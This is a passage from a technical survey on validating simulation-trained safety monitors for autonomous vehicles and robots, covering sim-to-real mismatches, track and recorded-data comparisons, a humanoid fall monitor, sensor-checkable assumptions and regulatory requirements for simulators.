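Multiplying the confidence in two assumptions treats their failures as independent. If the proof needs both assumptions and they tend to fail together, the result is too cautious. Assuming independence is more dangerous with backup sensors, where safety requires only one of the two to work, because it can overstate confidence. With 90% confidence in each sensor, it gives a combined confidence of 99%, although the true figure may be as low as 90%.

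Ruchkin and colleagues plan to use training data and simulations to learn how failures of different assumptions are related. Simulation suits this because the simulator records whether each assumption held, so engineers can count how often two of them fail together. But the count reflects only the common causes that the scenario program includes. If the water in the simulations is always clear, two sonar-based assumptions may appear independent when they aren't. The paper reports no experiments.

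Even a correct combined probability is only a lower bound on the probability of a safe mission, because a violated assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. A vehicle that misjudges the distance to an obstacle by more than the proof allows may still pass it safely. A system that switches to its safe controller whenever the combined confidence drops will therefore sometimes switch unnecessarily, even if every monitor is perfectly calibrated.

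## Whether the monitor works outside the simulator

All guarantees from simulated tests depend on real runs resembling the simulated ones. Real runs can differ in four ways, and engineers need a different check for each. Sensor data may look different, vehicles and people may move differently, some conditions may be more or less common than in simulation, and events may happen that the scenario program never described.

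### How each mismatch affects a monitor

Unrealistic sensor data can affect a monitor even if it uses no camera images. A TaxiNet monitor that observes only the time and the weather has reliable inputs, but its labels come from runs in which TaxiNet steered by rendered images. If real shadows disrupt TaxiNet's steering less than X-Plane's do, the monitor will raise needless alarms on clear afternoons, and if real rain disrupts it more than simulated rain, the monitor will miss violations. If a monitor uses images or the output of a perception module, its own inputs also change outside the simulator.

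The difference between simulation and reality can be large. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines object detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel. Detectors trained only on simulated event camera data from CARLA did poorly on real recordings, but they did much better when the training set included even a little real data.

Engineers can detect this mismatch by running the same network on matched real and simulated images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic data set that copies the camera path of real drives frame by frame. It tests one network that outputs a steering angle and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines, all without retraining, so any change in output comes from the images. A less direct check is whether the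 same conditions make perception worse in both simulation and reality. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle confirmed that perception got worse, as the simulations had suggested. This check helps engineers choose what a monitor should observe, but a monitor that outputs probabilities also depends on how much worse perception gets.

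If the simulated dynamics are wrong, the monitor may recognise the situation correctly but predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a car can stop in 3.3 seconds in the simulator but needs 5 on a real road because the surface is more slippery. A warning that comes between 3.3 and 5 seconds ahead is early enough in the simulator but may be too late on the road. Engineers can find such errors by replaying the commands from a recorded drive in the simulator and comparing the two paths.

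Errors in how a simulator models other road users are harder to find, because people react to one another. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the monitor learns that cutting in is safe. Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, use data to learn limits that other agents' actions stay within with high probability. They then check the system against all behaviour within those limits and use any counterexamples to refine the limits. One of their case studies is a lane change based on recordings of human drivers. Engineers could also use such limits to test a simulator. If real drivers often went beyond anything the simulated drivers do, the simulated drivers would be too tame.

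Even if a monitor observes a condition, simulating that condition at the wrong frequency distorts the monitor's overall error rates. Suppose it raises false alarms in 2% of dry runs and 10% of rainy ones. With rain in a third of runs, as in the TaxiNet program, the overall rate is 4.7%. At an airport where it rains in a tenth of runs, it is 2.8%. Engineers can detect this mismatch before any violation occurs by counting how often each condition appears in real runs. If only 6 of the first 60 real runs are rainy, the program's rate of one third is almost certainly wrong for that airport, since a true rate of one third would produce six or fewer rainy runs less than once in 10,000 times.

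Errors in test frequencies can also carry over into operation. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun uses failure probabilities from offline tests as prior knowledge for an online monitor. This makes good use of expensive tests, but if the prior averages over the wrong mixture of conditions, the monitor starts with a wrong estimate of risk.

When the monitor can't observe the condition, engineers have to compare its predictions with what happens. Violations are usually too rare for this, but engineers can use milder events instead. For example, they could train a second monitor to predict when the aircraft drifts more than 1 metre from the centreline, and measure the actual drifts in trials with an accurate positioning system. If the monitor's estimates over 500 real runs add up to 40 drifts but the aircraft drifts 90 times, something in the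 simulation is wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the frequencies, the images or the dynamics.

The last mismatch is a situation outside the program. A decision tree still gives a verdict there, without any evidence for it. If its only test of time is "later than noon", it treats 10 p.m. like 3 p.m., even though no run took place at night. A simple check that each value is within the program's ranges would catch this case, and it makes sense to run one beside every learned monitor. Such a check can't, however, detect a change in something that no sensor measures or that nobody thought to include. Some evaluations, such as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), assume that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD. That paper filters its experimental data accordingly, so its results apply only inside the ODD.

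### A comparison on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* compared simulated and real runs of the same scenarios. Fremont and researchers from Berkeley, the American Automobile Association and LG tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. They built a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, for the LGSVL driving simulator.

In their Scenic program, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops for a moment and walks on. The program varies how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stop (1 to 3 seconds). A run is unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.

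VerifAI generated 1,294 test cases, and 2% of them were unsafe in the simulator. The researchers chose seven cases for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes. They completed 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
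| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result therefore agreed with the simulator in 5 of 8 runs of cases it classified as unsafe (62.5%) and 14 of 15 runs of cases it classified as safe (93.3%). If the simulator's classifications were unrelated to the track results, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although repeated runs of one case aren't fully independent. So the simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests. The evidence that its safe classifications hold on the track is weaker, because five clearly safe runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 45%.

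The distances varied much more than the verdicts. In one case, the minimum distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs. In another, the minimum was 5.9 metres in simulation, but the real car once came within 1.9 metres.

Part of the difference came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at a set time or distance, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers also list GPS errors in the starting position, imperfect physics, simulated laser data with fewer points, synthetic images, and different computers running Apollo in the two settings.

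To remove the effect of timing, they took the pedestrian's actual movements from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. Two otherwise identical paths have a distance of 1 if one is delayed by a second or has one point a metre off. The average distance was 5 to 11 between real and simulated paths, and 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations of the same run. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation between repeated simulations must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

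The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. A small enough Skorokhod distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to the track. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't possible here, since the deviations are at least 5 metres or seconds and the safety limit is 2.5 metres.

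They also used Apollo's logs to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on ahead of them. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the only collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. That collision and one of the planning failures happened in the same test case.

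The study tested the vehicle without a learned monitor, so its agreement rates don't show how often a monitor's alarms would have been right. A monitor that uses Apollo's messages might learn the signs of indecisive planning in the simulator, while the failure on the track might come from perception. Both results would be "unsafe", but the messages before them would differ. To test a monitor in the same way, engineers would record its alarms in both settings without letting them affect the vehicle, then compare missed alarms, false alarms and warning times.

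### Finding simulated scenarios in real recordings

Track tests are slow, but developers have large collections of labelled recordings from real roads. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021), Kim, Shenoy and colleagues use a scenario program to search these recordings. Suppose a perception system fails in simulation whenever another car is 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside an intersection. Their algorithm finds real images of that situation, and engineers can test the system on them. If it fails on the real images too, the failure isn't just an artefact of the simulated ones.

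The search uses labels, such as the position, direction and type of each object, rather than the images. An image matches if the program could have generated its labels with some choice of random values. In the example, a car 7 metres ahead matches but one 12 metres ahead doesn't. The algorithm translates this test into logical constraints for a solver, and checks one feature at a time to keep the constraints small. It also works out which car in the image corresponds to which car in the program, and ignores any extra cars in the image.

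The researchers searched 700 images from nuScenes, a public data set, for five scenarios. They compared the results with the images that three people had unanimously selected:

| Scenario | Selected by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
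| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. It also found 20 others, of which 12 were correct matches that people had missed and eight were wrong because of errors in the labels. For example, a label placed a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the pavement. Developers can also use an empty result to identify situations they still need to record.

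A single moment is rarely enough for a monitor. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to behaviour over time. Its algorithm checks whether every object's recorded actions fit a scenario program for a given number of consecutive steps. In one program, a car follows its lane and changes lanes at some point between 15 metres and 1 metre from a stationary car. At 20 metres, only lane following fits this program, but at 14 metres changing lanes fits too.

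The algorithm was correct on 16 of 20 short videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. These models had a harder task because they also had to identify the objects. The algorithm's mistakes again came from wrong labels. A neural network had predicted what each car was doing, and in one video it labelled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn mid-manoeuvre. Searches also become slow with many objects, because eight objects can be matched to eight recorded ones in 40,320 ways.

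Both experiments search for matching recordings, but neither runs a perception system or a monitor on them. They therefore show that engineers can find the data, but not how often simulated failures also occur in reality. The number of matches also limits what the comparison can prove. If a detector misses the other car in 30% of simulated images and in none of seven real ones, its real miss rate could still be 30%, because at that rate it would detect the car in all seven images 8% of the time. With no misses in 50 matches, a real miss rate of 30% would be practically ruled out.

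The recordings may also cover only a small part of the scenario's range. If the program spreads distances evenly between 4 and 10 metres but all the real cars are 9 metres away, a lower failure rate in the recordings may only reflect the greater distance. Recreating each recorded scene in the simulator from its labels would give a fairer comparison, because the positions would match.

Recordings are also limited as tests of a monitor because, in most of them, a person or a different system was driving. If the monitor predicts that the learned controller will leave the lane, engineers can't check that prediction against the recording, because that controller wasn't steering. They can check whether the monitor gives similar risk estimates for real and simulated versions of a scene, but they need runs with the actual controller to count missed alarms.

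### Monitors on real robots

Few published studies test simulation-trained monitors on real machines. The results for TaxiNet's monitors and EvoEye come only from simulators. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt at transfer in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. They trained a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, entirely in simulation and then used it on the real robot without retraining.

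Their monitor estimates whether a balancing controller could still bring the robot to a stable standing position within three seconds. If that looks doubtful, the balancing controller takes over from the walking controller. To guard against inaccurate simulated dynamics, they used the common method of randomly varying the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the response of its motors in simulation, so that the real values would probably lie within the simulated range.

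Feng and colleagues also dealt with undescribed situations by using a second learned controller to push the simulated robot into states unfamiliar to the monitor, then adding those states to the training data. In operation, the monitor treats any state that remains too unfamiliar as unrecoverable. On simulated pushes unlike those in the starting conditions, 30 rounds of this exploration raised the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised from 67% to 89%.

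They tested the complete system in 4,096 simulated walks per setting, once with a healthy walking controller and once with one that suffered from severe sensor noise and dropouts:

| Walking controller | Pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Walks with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | Up to 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
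| Degraded | Up to 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy controller, the monitor predicted every fall in advance, so the remaining 8.9% happened because the takeover came too late or the balancing controller failed. Feng and colleagues give no such figures for the real robot. Their video shows that the monitor can work on the hardware, but not how often it is wrong. They expect fewer falls than in simulation because a real robot has one fixed set of properties, while the simulation covers a wide range. This assumes that the real robot's properties lie well within that range. The real robot also has to estimate its height and speed with a small neural network, which adds a source of error.

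Other studies give figures for real robots, but they don't test transfer from simulation. *ReAP* (2026) monitors a robot that folds cloth, stacks plates and picks up cubes. The researchers trained and calibrated the monitor on real successes and failures of each task. Its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, averaged 0.804 over the three tasks.

*RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures (83%) while a real robot packed reels, and 11 of 12 (92%) while a simulated one sorted toolboxes. It triggered no needless recoveries in either task. The rates are close, but they come from different tasks and few failures. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on the real robot runs from about 59% to 96%. Comparing simulated and real performance directly would require running the same monitor on the same task in both settings.

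### Assumptions that the sensors can check

Better simulators don't help with things that nobody thought to simulate. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes three degrees of ignorance about an environment. Engineers may know how it behaves except for some numbers, such as the friction of a road. They may know what is in it but not how those things behave. Or they may not know what is in it. For the last two cases, he proposes starting from the system and its sensors instead of the environment, and working out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee safety.

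Seshia gives the example of a self-driving car that travels at 20 metres per second past a lane of five slower cars, any of which might pull out. Suppose it needs 40 metres to stop, which he counts as two seconds. Lanes are about 3 metres wide and cars at most 2, so a car in the middle of its lane has to move about a metre sideways to get in the way. The self-driving car is safe for the moment if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so their sideways speed doesn't matter yet. The laser scanner measures these speeds, and the monitor repeats the check with every new reading.

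Nobody has to predict why or how often a car might pull out, but the numbers have to be right. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in two seconds only if it doesn't slow down. Braking evenly to a stop over that distance takes four seconds, so a real monitor would need stricter speed limits.

In general, let Φ be the safety specification, written so that the available sensors can check it over a short period. Seshia looks for an assumption Ψ, about the system's state, its sensor readings and its outputs, such that

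Ψ ⇒ Φ

holds in every environment that could produce those readings. Ψ should be as weak as possible, to avoid needless alarms. It must also be quick to check, and it has to fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react.

For small problems, a program can find Ψ automatically. It builds a graph of all the ways the environment could force a violation, then cuts every path at least a chosen number of steps before the violation. The monitor watches for the moves at these cuts. In Seshia's example, a car has to keep another car in sight while a third may move between them. With one step of warning, the program found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should make the system call the human driver. The method requires a world divided into discrete positions, and the graph becomes too large for realistic traffic.

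It also relies on a model of the sensors. If rain hides a car from the laser scanner, the monitor will raise no alarm as long as the visible cars behave as expected. Seshia argues that sensors are still easier to model than environments because there are far fewer types of them. That seems right for a laser scanner. For TaxiNet, the assumption would be something like the network's estimate being within half a metre of the true position. Checking that requires a second source of position, and a learned monitor was needed because there wasn't one.

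### What regulators ask of a simulation

Regulators accept simulation as evidence for the safety of automated vehicles, but manufacturers have to show that it deserves trust. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) and the validation guidelines of the UNECE, the United Nations body behind many international vehicle rules, name the same five properties to assess:

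- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** the training and experience its users need, and how well they manage the process.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the vehicle's ODD and the assessment in question.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires manufacturers to show that a simulation tool is valid for the relevant scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests.

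A manufacturer therefore can't validate a simulator once and use it for everything. A simulator that reproduces braking distances well may still draw shadows badly, which hardly matters for testing brakes but could invalidate the training data of a monitor like TaxiNet's. So evidence for a learned monitor should include a comparison of its inputs, alarms and warning times in matched simulated and physical runs.
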